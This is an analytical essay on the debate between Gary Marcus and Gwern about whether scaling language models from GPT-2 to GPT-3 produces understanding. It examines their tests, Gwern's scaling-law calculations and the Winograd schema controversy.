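# Gwern and Gary Marcus on the scaling hypothesis and the limits of deep learning

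## Marcus's case against language models before GPT-3

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that a simple, general neural network will become ever more intelligent as it is trained with more parameters, data and computing power. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays online, made the case for it in 2020, after OpenAI had produced a text-writing program called GPT-3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for work on how children learn language, argued that such programs do not understand what they write and would need other machinery to do so. Marcus often writes with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and the two published the book *Rebooting AI* in 2019. Marcus had worked out his position on GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, and it was his starting point in the dispute over GPT-3.

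### Language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. It can write text by making such predictions repeatedly. The network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program gives the network a passage, and the network computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next one slightly more probable. After billions of words, the parameters encode whatever regularities helped the network predict the text.

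A person uses the finished model by typing a prompt, a text for the model to continue. The software usually picks each next piece of text at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different continuations.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose. It could also summarise, translate and answer questions to a modest standard without being trained for those tasks. OpenAI also listed failures, such as stories in which fires burn under water, and said that a good sample usually took a few tries. The company expected more data and computing power to improve the results.

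GPT-3 was released in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, well over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used almost the same design as for GPT-2; the one change they name is in how some layers of the network connect each word to the words before it. The training text also grew. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) gives its size as 570 gigabytes, but according to Brown and colleagues that figure covers only the filtered web pages, and they added books and Wikipedia. Because so little else changed, comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 comes fairly close to testing scale alone.

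### The argument of the GPT-2 essay

Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared. He framed the essay around the question of where knowledge comes from. Nativists, who Marcus says include Kant, Noam Chomsky and himself, hold that minds start with substantial structure, such as a grammar or a basic grasp of objects. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke hold that nearly all knowledge comes from experience.

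Marcus considered GPT-2 as good a test of Locke's view as anyone had built. Its designers gave it no grammar, no list of nouns and verbs, and no prior notion of space, time or objects. He conceded that no system is a completely blank slate, since somebody has to choose the network's layout and learning rule, but he thought GPT-2 came very close. GPT-2 was also relevant to a 2015 suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), that lists of numbers could represent thoughts and that machines using them would acquire common sense.

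Marcus credited GPT-2 with fluent and almost always grammatical prose. He noted that it mostly kept to its topic and characters, handled typing errors and got some factual questions right, all without hand-written rules. But he argued that it could not follow a simple sequence of events or reliably predict what would happen next.

That complaint rests on Marcus's view that understanding a story means keeping track of people and objects as the story changes them, so that a reader can say who did what to whom, where, when and why. Marcus calls this interpretation and distinguishes it from prediction. He was responding to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have "the equivalent of understanding". Marcus replied that people do predict words as they read, but that they also understand sentences they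 did not predict. Shakespeare's first audience, for example, understood a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, though they could hardly have predicted the comparison.

The reply works against anyone who equates prediction with understanding, but it is weaker against Sutskever's claim, which was about perfect prediction. People can understand without predicting, but it does not follow that a machine could predict everything without understanding anything. Someone who correctly guessed the last line of every arithmetic problem would have to be able to add, or do something equivalent. Gwern later built the case for scale on roughly this idea.

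Marcus concluded that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had so far failed, because huge quantities of text and computing power had yielded "superficial and unreliable" knowledge. He thought it was time to fund other approaches.

### The tests

Marcus tested GPT-2 informally. He typed the start of a passage whose sensible ending is obvious to a person, let the model finish it, and judged the result himself. He pointed readers to TalktoTransformer.com. According to OpenAI, Adam King had set up the site so that anyone could try the released models. Marcus also repeated some prompts on a second site, which returned three continuations at a time, and got similar results.

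The best-known prompt describes putting two trophies on a table and adding another, then leaves the total for GPT-2 to fill in. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies". When Marcus had pointed out similar errors in October 2019, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus therefore extended the tests to people and animals, locations, cause and effect, medical advice and simple logic. Several of these prompts appeared in the essay only as pictures, but the Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* later reproduced them as text. In one, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub near an old mill town and goes home. GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere".

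Another group of prompts concerned languages. GPT-2 did well with large cities, giving Greek as the fluent language of a narrator who grew up in Athens and Italian for one from Rome. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to appear less often in the training text, and counted one success, Spanish for the Catalan city of Figueres. For Mykonos, GPT-2 gave Creole. Another of the misses, Spanish for Trenton, New Jersey, is open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten objected that an American who bothers to mention being fluent in a language probably does not mean English. Spanish is a decent guess as a continuation of ordinary writing, but Marcus marked it as the answer to a reasoning question, although nothing in the prompt indicated that it was one.

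Overall success rates are scarce. The Gradient essay gives one: GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019. Marcus does not say there how many questions the benchmark had or how he marked them. Two of the questions, which he published elsewhere, ask where someone's clothes are after a trip to the dry cleaner's and how many frogs are left on a log. Random guessing would get almost none of these right, so a score of about one in five suggests that GPT-2 had learned something, though not enough to be reliable.

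Marcus also found that GPT-2's answers changed from one trial to the next. He gave it a prompt about a man from Delphi, which is in Greece, and asked what language the man most likely speaks. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". Some of this variation comes from random sampling, and a single bad answer shows only that the model gave it an appreciable probability. But Marcus's standard was reliability, and the variation fails that standard because a person who understood the question would not say Latin one time in three.

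### The alternative: hybrid AI

In *The Next Decade in AI*, published in February 2020, Marcus set out what he would build instead. He wanted a system with "robust" intelligence, one that applies what it has learned in one setting to others as dependably as an ordinary adult does. He thought this required four things that GPT-2 lacks, at least in explicit form.

One of Marcus's proposals is a hybrid architecture, which joins neural networks to the symbol manipulation of ordinary computer programs. A program that adds 2 to *x* works for every number *x*, including numbers it has never been given. Marcus's example of a network that cannot generalise this way is a multilayer perceptron, an old and simple type, trained to copy binary numbers. If every training example is even, the last digit is always 0, so the network keeps producing 0 there and returns 1110 when given 1111. Marcus had found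 in 1998 that adding more layers or units did not help. In the hybrid, symbols are meant to fix this failure to generalise beyond the training examples, while the neural network does the learning, which symbol systems have always done badly. The perceptron result does not transfer directly to GPT-2, because it depends on each output digit having its own parameters, and GPT-2 is a Transformer, which applies the same parameters at every position in a text.

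Marcus also wanted a large store of general and causal knowledge, some of it built in from the start. This was meant to fill gaps in what a model learns from text, since writers seldom state what every reader already knows, such as what happens to the contents of a broken bottle. With Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, Marcus had earlier written down general axioms about objects, liquids and containers that a machine might use to infer that water leaves a lidded kettle only by the spout. He thought most knowledge would still have to be learned, but that starting with frameworks for time, space and causality would make the learning easier.

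Reasoning puts such knowledge to use. It is supposed to spare a system from memorising, or interpolating between, an endless number of cases. A machine that has the rule that all humans are mortal does not need a separate entry for Plato. Marcus's best example was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense in formal logic, which could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* know and intend. But he acknowledged that people first had to translate the plot into logic by hand, and he described the results of decades of work on Cyc as not compelling.

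Marcus calls the last ingredient a cognitive model, an internal record of the people and things in a situation that the system updates as events happen. A reader who is told that a shelf holds two books and that someone has added another pictures three. Marcus traced GPT-2's dry-cleaning error, in which it put the clothes "at my mom's house", directly to the lack of such a record. He saw the same lack in Meena, a Google chatbot that named one band as both its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

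Marcus's diagnosis is orderly, and each part corresponds to a failure he could point to, but it was much less complete as a plan. In early 2020 no one had built the design he proposed, whereas the language model he criticized was a working program, though with obvious faults. He cited hybrids that beat pure neural networks on particular tasks, such as answering questions about pictures. But he knew of no system that could learn axioms like the ones about containers, and he said nobody had yet automated the building of rich cognitive models from text.

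### Three claims, and what the tests support

In his writing from this period, Marcus makes three claims that both sides later conflated. He says that GPT-2 fails at everyday reasoning, that larger models of the same kind will keep failing, and that a correct answer from such a model is no sign of understanding.

The GPT-2 tests support the claim about GPT-2. Marcus chose the tests, there were few of them, and the marking was loose in places, but the errors were gross and appeared across many subjects. OpenAI had itself reported similar errors. Taken together, GPT-2's answers about the trophies, the keys and Delphi make it hard to believe that it could be trusted to follow a story.

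GPT-2's failures in Marcus's essay are weak evidence about larger models, because measuring the effect of size requires comparing models of different sizes, and the essay tests only one system. OpenAI had looked at the same sort of failure and expected scale to reduce it. Marcus expected otherwise because of a separate argument. In *The Next Decade in AI* he wrote that systems without structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". This is a forecast about larger networks only if training on more text will not produce such internal models. Marcus thought it would not, and compared hoping for it to "waiting for a miracle". His one piece of evidence about scale was Meena, which was trained on more than eight times as much text as GPT-2 and still contradicted itself. But the two systems were built differently, and Marcus himself wrote only that more data alone was "probably"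 not the answer. The next model could still test that claim, and a later version of GPT-3 got most of the GPT-2 prompts right.

No number of wrong answers can establish Marcus's claim that correct answers are not evidence of understanding. He argued for it by analogy. Nigel Richards won a French Scrabble tournament without knowing French, and ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, struck some users as a sympathetic listener although it worked almost entirely by matching keywords. In a 2022 interview, Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*, he added that a mimic can get a long way because almost any subject has already come up in nearly a trillion words of text. The Delphi prompts support a modest version of the claim. If the same question yields Greek on one run and Latin on the next, the Greek answer deserves little credit. But this argument weakens as a model's answers become consistent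 across repeated trials and new wordings. Someone who counts wrong answers against understanding but gives no weight to right ones, however consistent, is no longer treating the tests as evidence.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus described another way to settle part of the question. He allowed that a neural network might come to manipulate symbols without its designers intending it or even noticing. If a successful network worked this way, he would count it as a victory for symbols as well as for neural networks. If nothing inside it corresponded to symbol manipulation, he would count it as a defeat for symbols. Researchers would have to examine how the network computes its answers, because prompts alone cannot reveal this.

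## Gwern's scaling hypothesis, 2020

Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* on 28 May 2020 and has revised it since, so it now mixes remarks from different years. He describes the state of the field as of 26 October 2020 in one passage and as of December 2020 in a footnote, and he added an editorial comment in October 2025. Most other passages are undated, though the main argument clearly goes back to 2020.

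### Few-shot learning as the surprise

Gwern started from few-shot learning, which GPT-3 could do and GPT-2 mostly could not. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. The examples usually raised its score, even though the network's parameters did not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Gwern calls this ability meta-learning, because he thinks that training on sufficiently varied text had taught the network how to learn.

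He thought the ability came from scale because Brown and colleagues had also trained seven smaller models, and the larger models gained more from the examples across 42 benchmarks. Gwern admits that this surprised him, because other large models of the time had led him to think that the returns to size were already fading and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Some researchers had concluded the same from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, after doubling model size raised the best score by only 1.5%. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples, and to 86.4% with them.

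Brown and colleagues were more cautious than Gwern about what the examples do. They also used the word "meta-learning", but left open in a footnote whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Critics later attacked Gwern's bolder reading.

### The pretraining thesis

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so its other abilities need explaining. Gwern explains them with the pretraining thesis, which holds that people's writing depends on logic, causes, motives and the persistence of objects, so a model that predicts the writing well enough has to capture those things.

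He illustrates this by following a model's loss in bits per character as it trains. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice where both answers are equally likely. An untrained model treats all 256 possible values of a byte as equally likely, so its loss is 8 bits. Learning which letters are common cuts the loss to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation cuts it to 3 or 4. Learning which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", cuts it to just under 3. At around 2 bits sentences start to make sense, and between 2 and 1 the output sounds human for a few sentences. Gwern estimates the human loss at about 0.7 bits. These numbers are only illustrative, and he based them on watching small networks that predict one letter at a time.

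Gwern's argument depends on how small the late improvements are. His example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has to guess between "he" and "she" loses one bit on that word. Averaged over the sentence's roughly seventy characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Treating a living person in a story as dead ten sentences later adds far less to the average loss. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit between a good model and a person consist largely of such rare errors, and that a model can remove them only by keeping track of who is who and what causes what. Marcus wanted engineers to build that kind of record into a system, whereas Gwern expected it to arise as a by-product of prediction.

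*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives some theoretical support for part of this argument. It describes how uncertainty about the next piece of text falls as a model takes in more of the preceding text, which fits Gwern's claim that late gains come from connections across long stretches of text. But using these statistical connections doesn't necessarily require reasoning. For example, a model can learn that a name from page one is likely to recur on page three without understanding the plot.

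### From memorising to general rules

A network can also lower its loss by memorising, which is roughly what Marcus suspected GPT-2 of doing. Gwern argues that memorising stops helping once the data are varied enough. He pictures a large network as a huge collection of sub-models whose errors tend to average out, leaving a preference for simple solutions. Sub-models that memorise learn fastest, so they dominate early in training or when there is little data.

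Gwern uses addition as an example. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so for a small dataset, storing the sums takes less space. But a stored list cannot cover every sum on the internet, and as the examples accumulate, the list becomes larger than the method. At some point, he suggests, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums is one that adds. He cites a 2021 paper for this kind of abrupt switch, so he must have added at least the citation after 2020.

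Gwern's best evidence comes from video games. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and did worse on others, while programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had not seen before. The account was still a conjecture for language models, and Gwern calls the underlying questions "heavily debated". GPT-3's arithmetic was mixed evidence. Gwern notes that its five-digit addition improved markedly when the numbers had commas, and he blames the weaker results without commas on the way the software splits numbers into fragments. This suggests that the benchmark understated GPT-3's skill, but also that GPT-3 had not yet learned a general rule like Marcus's *x* + 2.

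### The strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the Transformer, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

Gwern attributed a weak version of the hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On this view, general intelligence also needs very large networks, but researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part, such as memory, exploration or planning, and then assemble the parts. Gwern thought this might take DeepMind another decade or two. OpenAI was betting on the strong version, partly because it could not outspend DeepMind on the same approach.

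These labels are Gwern's interpretation of how the laboratories behaved. He says he is unsure of the views of Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. His main evidence that others doubted the strong version was that they were not acting on it. As of 26 October 2020, nobody else had trained a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, though that could equally reflect cost or caution. Marcus rejected the strong version outright. Like supporters of the weak version, he believed that important parts were still missing, but he wanted some of them to be symbolic.

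### The scaling-law calculation

Gwern also tried to work out how much further scaling had to go. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, provided that neither of the other two is holding the model back. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and saw only small deviations. Gwern used this formula for it:

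loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second kept up for a day. Because the exponent is small, ten times more compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 2.57 × 0.675, or about 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give a loss of about 1.24.

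Gwern guessed, from patchy results on other tests, that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person, which puts human error at about 0.86. By the formula, reaching 0.86 would take about 8 billion petaflop/s-days of compute, or 2.2 million times what GPT-3 used. He estimated that this would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. He calls the extrapolation irresponsible.

Gwern seems to have mixed units when he compared GPT-3 with GPT-2. He gives GPT-2's loss as 3.3, says that GPT-3 "halved" it to 1.73, and asks what a further fall of about 30% would bring. His 3.3 is in bits, because he took the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, a related measure of error that was about 10. Kaplan and colleagues measure loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Brown and colleagues almost certainly use nats too, since the formula by Kaplan and colleagues predicts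 a loss of about 1.76 nats for GPT-3's compute. GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.3, which matches their formula for a model of its size. The fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was therefore about a quarter.

Even that is approximate, because the two models were tested on different text. The GPT-2 figure is for WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The GPT-3 figure is for held-out text from a broader mixture, 60% of which was filtered pages from Common Crawl, a general archive of the web.

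The table below converts Gwern's figures into common units. A token is a word or word fragment. The last column assumes 4.2 characters per token, the average in the dataset used by Kaplan and colleagues.

| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Gwern's guess at human level | 0.86 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

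The correction helps Gwern in one respect. He thought the next thousandfold increase would bring a smaller proportional improvement than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In consistent units the two improvements are about the same size, so anyone impressed by GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 had reason to take the next increase seriously.

It is a bigger problem for his estimates of human performance. The pretraining thesis puts people at about 0.7 bits per character, but his guess of 0.86 nats per token works out at about 0.3 bits per character. If 0.7 were right for this kind of text, GPT-3 would already have predicted it better than people do, while still making mistakes no person would. The comparison is rough, because the 0.7 figure comes from other texts and methods. But either the human benchmark is unreliable or matching people at prediction does not bring human understanding, and in both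 cases the 2.2 million figure is a poor measure of the distance to human intelligence.

The formula also lets loss fall towards zero as compute grows, although some of any text is unpredictable, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that the trend must flatten eventually. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), published that October, adds a constant for the "irreducible loss" that scaling cannot remove. If that constant is above 0.86 for a given text, no amount of compute will reach Gwern's target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the same constant and treats such laws as local descriptions of data, since the slope can change from one setting to another. There is also no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The formula predicted loss well for the next order of magnitude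 or two, but Gwern's human-level estimate extrapolates it over more than six.

### Whether lower loss brings greater intelligence

Gwern himself doubted the pretraining thesis at first. He calls it "logically impeccable" but says it felt like a magic trick. Many algorithms are intelligent in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. He worried that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or that a network might use all its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed his mind, because he took it as evidence that the approach worked at an affordable scale.

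Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what larger models would learn, and he knew of nobody else who did. In the footnote from December 2020, he added that almost no researcher had been willing to say which abilities would appear at which size. The scaling law predicted a number, but nobody could work out from it which abilities a model would have.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021) based an objection on this gap in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft from July 2021. It was published that November with a warning that nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it. The post accepts that loss will keep falling, perhaps as far as the randomness in text allows, and that a perfect predictor would have most human abilities. But it questions whether models will become more intelligent fast enough to matter. The abilities people care about might all require the last small reductions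 in loss, which would take far more compute than anyone could afford.

Gwern's evidence against that possibility was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but nostalgebraist thought this evidence was weaker than it looked. A few-shot score mixes two skills, working out which task is wanted and doing it. Larger models are better at both, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing about what the tester wants. Experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer on language models, supported this for translation. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it did not attempt a translation, and examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear. nostalgebraist also pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task, usually with more examples.

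nostalgebraist also argued that training favours gradual, even improvement. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% therefore lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, and a growing model gains most by patching its worst weaknesses. On this view small models already have most abilities in a noisy form, and larger ones go longer between blunders that are just as absurd when they come. One GPT-3 sample about Harry Potter kills Dumbledore and later has him alive in the hospital wing.

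janus replied in a comment under the post that gradual improvement can still produce sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. nostalgebraist had not considered this and granted that it might explain why arithmetic seemed to appear abruptly in GPT-3, but argued that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps and had improved smoothly, so the effect should be strong only where accuracy per step is passing through the critical range. In an addendum, nostalgebraist also acknowledged early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

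They also disagreed about what GPT-3's successes show. janus had found that GPT-3 sorted a list of five integers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% after ten examples, and 76% when the request looked like Python documentation. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always use the skill. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 was blending compressed memories of programming tutorials. The scores fit both explanations. Much longer lists would be a better test, since a general method should still work on them and a blend of remembered examples should not.

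janus's arithmetic answers the claim that smooth progress in loss must mean unremarkable progress in ability. It does not restore Gwern's inference, because it gives no way to tell in advance which tasks are near the critical range. In 2021 the only way to find out was to build larger models and test them.

### The critics and the Winograd schemas

Gwern ends the main essay with a section called "Critiquing The Critics", which attacks eminent researchers who spent the mid-2010s explaining why deep learning would stall. He says that they were wrong and mostly never admitted it. He complains that they spoke with authority but made no numerical predictions that could be proved wrong. He asks anyone still sure that general AI is decades away whether they predicted GPT-3 in writing, and which result on which task would change their mind. The demand for testable predictions is fair, and it applies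 to Marcus's claim that larger models would keep failing. It also applies to Gwern, since he had just said that he could not tell which abilities would come next.

Gwern attacks Marcus by name in an undated footnote, writing that GPT-3 and another large model, T5, had made "people like Gary Marcus" nervous. Gwern adds that these people were now preparing excuses for why Winograd schemas were never good measures of common sense.

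A Winograd schema is a puzzle about a pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed such pairs of sentences in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, because he thought choosing correctly required common-sense reasoning. Davis wrote most of the standard collection. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles had reached 90.1% on the standard set. WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 crowd-written puzzles, was meant to be harder. Gwern guessed from the graphs that models would solve it by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

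Marcus and Davis did later find the test inadequate, concluding with their co-authors in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) that solving the schemas does not show common-sense reasoning. But they presented this as their own mistake, writing that the arguments linking the test to common sense and to intelligence "both turned out to be false" and that the success of language models went against their "expectations and predictions". Gwern had complained that critics never make this kind of admission.

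The timing also counts against the footnote. The schemas had largely been solved by the end of 2019, before GPT-3 existed. In April 2020, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), by the same five authors, already said that the success of language models had exposed a weakness in the design. The puzzles were meant to be impossible to solve from word associations, and this had proved the hardest condition to meet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had raised the broader worry in February 2011, when he warned Davis by email that people would find clever tricks for the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding.

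Some of the evidence for Kocijan and colleagues' new view holds whether or not one dislikes the result. Other researchers had found that simple word patterns give away the answers to 37 of the 273 standard puzzles, and that scores dropped significantly under stricter testing. Kocijan and colleagues concede, however, that the stricter tests covered only models with extra training on the task, so the tests do not show whether a model like GPT-3 would also score lower.

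Gwern was still right that the standard had moved. The designers had said that a program scoring well above chance would achieve something significant "by way of understanding", but when programs did so, the designers decided that the test had measured something else. Reinterpreting a test this way can be an honest correction once, but not after every success. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the puzzles with open-ended questions about long documents, or with interactive probing of what a system understands. Marcus and Davis had by then tried something similar on GPT-3.

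## GPT-3, Bloviator and the argument over prompts, 2020

OpenAI began letting selected people use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, including Gwern but not Marcus or Davis. Others reached the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of it. Users soon found that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on how they phrased the question. By August, much of the dispute was about whether a wrong answer was the fault of the model or of the person who wrote the prompt.

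### The GPT-2 examples on GPT-3

In the summer of 2020, Gwern tested GPT-3 on the examples Marcus had used with GPT-2. A contributor to the web forum LessWrong did the same, apparently through AI Dungeon, and posted a transcript. The contributor reported that Gwern's test was more thorough and had the same results.

One of Marcus's prompts, as Astral Codex Ten quotes it, was an unfinished statement about four plates. The LessWrong tester instead set up a conversation with Stephen Hawking, described in the prompt as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. This description made GPT-3 more likely to predict what a competent person would say.

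The tester then asked six questions. GPT-3's Hawking counted two cookies on two plates, said that a dropped anvil would crush a foot and that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would be fatal, and worked out that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. But it gave eight as the total for three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line too, which corrected Hawking and gave the right number. For three plates with two cookies each, it answered six. The tester recalled retrying once, because the program had frozen.

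The tester concluded that Marcus was wrong and that GPT-3 has some common sense, though less than an adult. GPT-3 got five out of six answers right, far better than GPT-2 had done. But the tester had changed the wording as well as the model, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to scale.

Other users had more trouble with the cookie problem. One got the right total for four plates of two cookies each by presenting the problem as a textbook exercise. Another tried that exercise in AI Dungeon and needed 20 attempts to get an eight, since GPT-3 mostly answered four or offered several numbers. Even the successful attempt misstated the number of cookies, saying, "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8."

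### The article and the test list

Marcus and Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020. They granted that GPT-3 writes fluent English but argued that it misunderstands the world too often for anyone to trust its output. They printed six failures, one each in biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, one in keeping track of objects, and one non sequitur. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access to GPT-3, ran the tests for them. They complained that OpenAI had put off their own repeated requests for access while admitting journalists, and called this a serious breach of scientific ethics.

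Marcus and Davis published the full results separately online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests with GPT-3's continuations and the mark they gave each one. They marked 71 continuations as successes (reasonable), 70 as failures (clearly unreasonable) and 16 as flawed (nearly right or barely possible).

They called these numbers "essentially meaningless", with good reason. They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them in AI Dungeon first and dropped those that the game answered reasonably, without keeping a record, so the success rate is probably too low by an unknown amount. The list also includes near-duplicates, some of which are re-runs after typing errors. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) puts the number of distinct examples at about 80. The magazine article gives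 no totals. Readers who did not follow its link to the list saw six failures and one success with a reworded prompt, and could not have known that GPT-3 had succeeded on about half the tests.

Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings. One was temperature 0, at which GPT-3 always produces its most likely continuation. The other, which he preferred for his own purposes, was a temperature of 0.7, with the least likely continuations cut off and a penalty on words already used. The results are very different when the marks are counted separately for each setting.

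| Setting | Success | Failure | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 (59%) | 29 | 5 | 82 |
| Summers-Stay's settings | 23 (31%) | 41 | 11 | 75 |

The list contains 75 pairs in which the same prompt ran at both settings. GPT-3 succeeded at both settings in 18 pairs, only at temperature 0 in 27, only at Summers-Stay's settings in 5, and at neither in 25. These pairs allow a safer comparison of the settings than the overall totals do, because the prompts are the same.

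Some of the gap does come from the marking. Marcus and Davis did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating itself, which it tends to do at temperature 0, but they did penalise it for wandering off the subject, which it did more at the other setting. In one story, a sack of potatoes is on top of the flour a baker needs. GPT-3 correctly had the baker move the potatoes, but they marked the answer as a failure because it then added that someone had stolen the butter.

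Some of the individual passes and failures are also open to dispute. Marcus and Davis marked as a failure a continuation in which a diner with no spoon asks to share a neighbour's, and they passed one in which a child was born in Barcelona but has never been there.

### Grape juice and the dining table

In the article's first example, the prompt says that you have poured a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly added a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." MIT Technology Review printed this with the comment that GPT-3 seemed to think grape juice was a poison, although Ocean Spray sells a mixture of the two juices.

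The online list has three more versions of the story, with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three of GPT-3's continuations, and Marcus and Davis marked each one as a success. Those marks look generous given the grape juice result, because if the drinker comes to harm whatever is in the glass, a trip to hospital after bleach is no evidence that GPT-3 took the bleach into account. At Summers-Stay's settings the results were, if anything, the wrong way round. The juice with bleach "tastes OK", while in one run grape juice made the drinker very sick a few days later.

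Marcus and Davis found a prompt that worked. They told GPT-3 that some of the following actions have serious consequences and others are fine, repeated the story, and asked it to choose between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". It chose the safe one. Guessing would give that answer half the time, and they don't report trying the same prompt with bleach, so this success is weak evidence that GPT-3 knew anything about juice.

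In another example, the prompt describes a dining table that is too wide for the doorway to the living room and breaks off at what you will have to do. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had you remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take away the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that most people would tip the table on its side or take off its legs. They added that a door comes off at the hinges and that a table saw, which is built into a bench, could not cut a standing door. With the same prompt at Summers-Stay's settings, GPT-3 had you take the table apart, which they marked as a success, but only the failure appeared in the magazine.

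They made the same choice with a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The published version drifts into the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the temperature 0 version, which they had also marked as a success, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass. These omissions matter little to the charge that GPT-3 is unreliable, since a system that sometimes suggests sawing a door in half is unreliable, but they matter more to the article's subtitle claim that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

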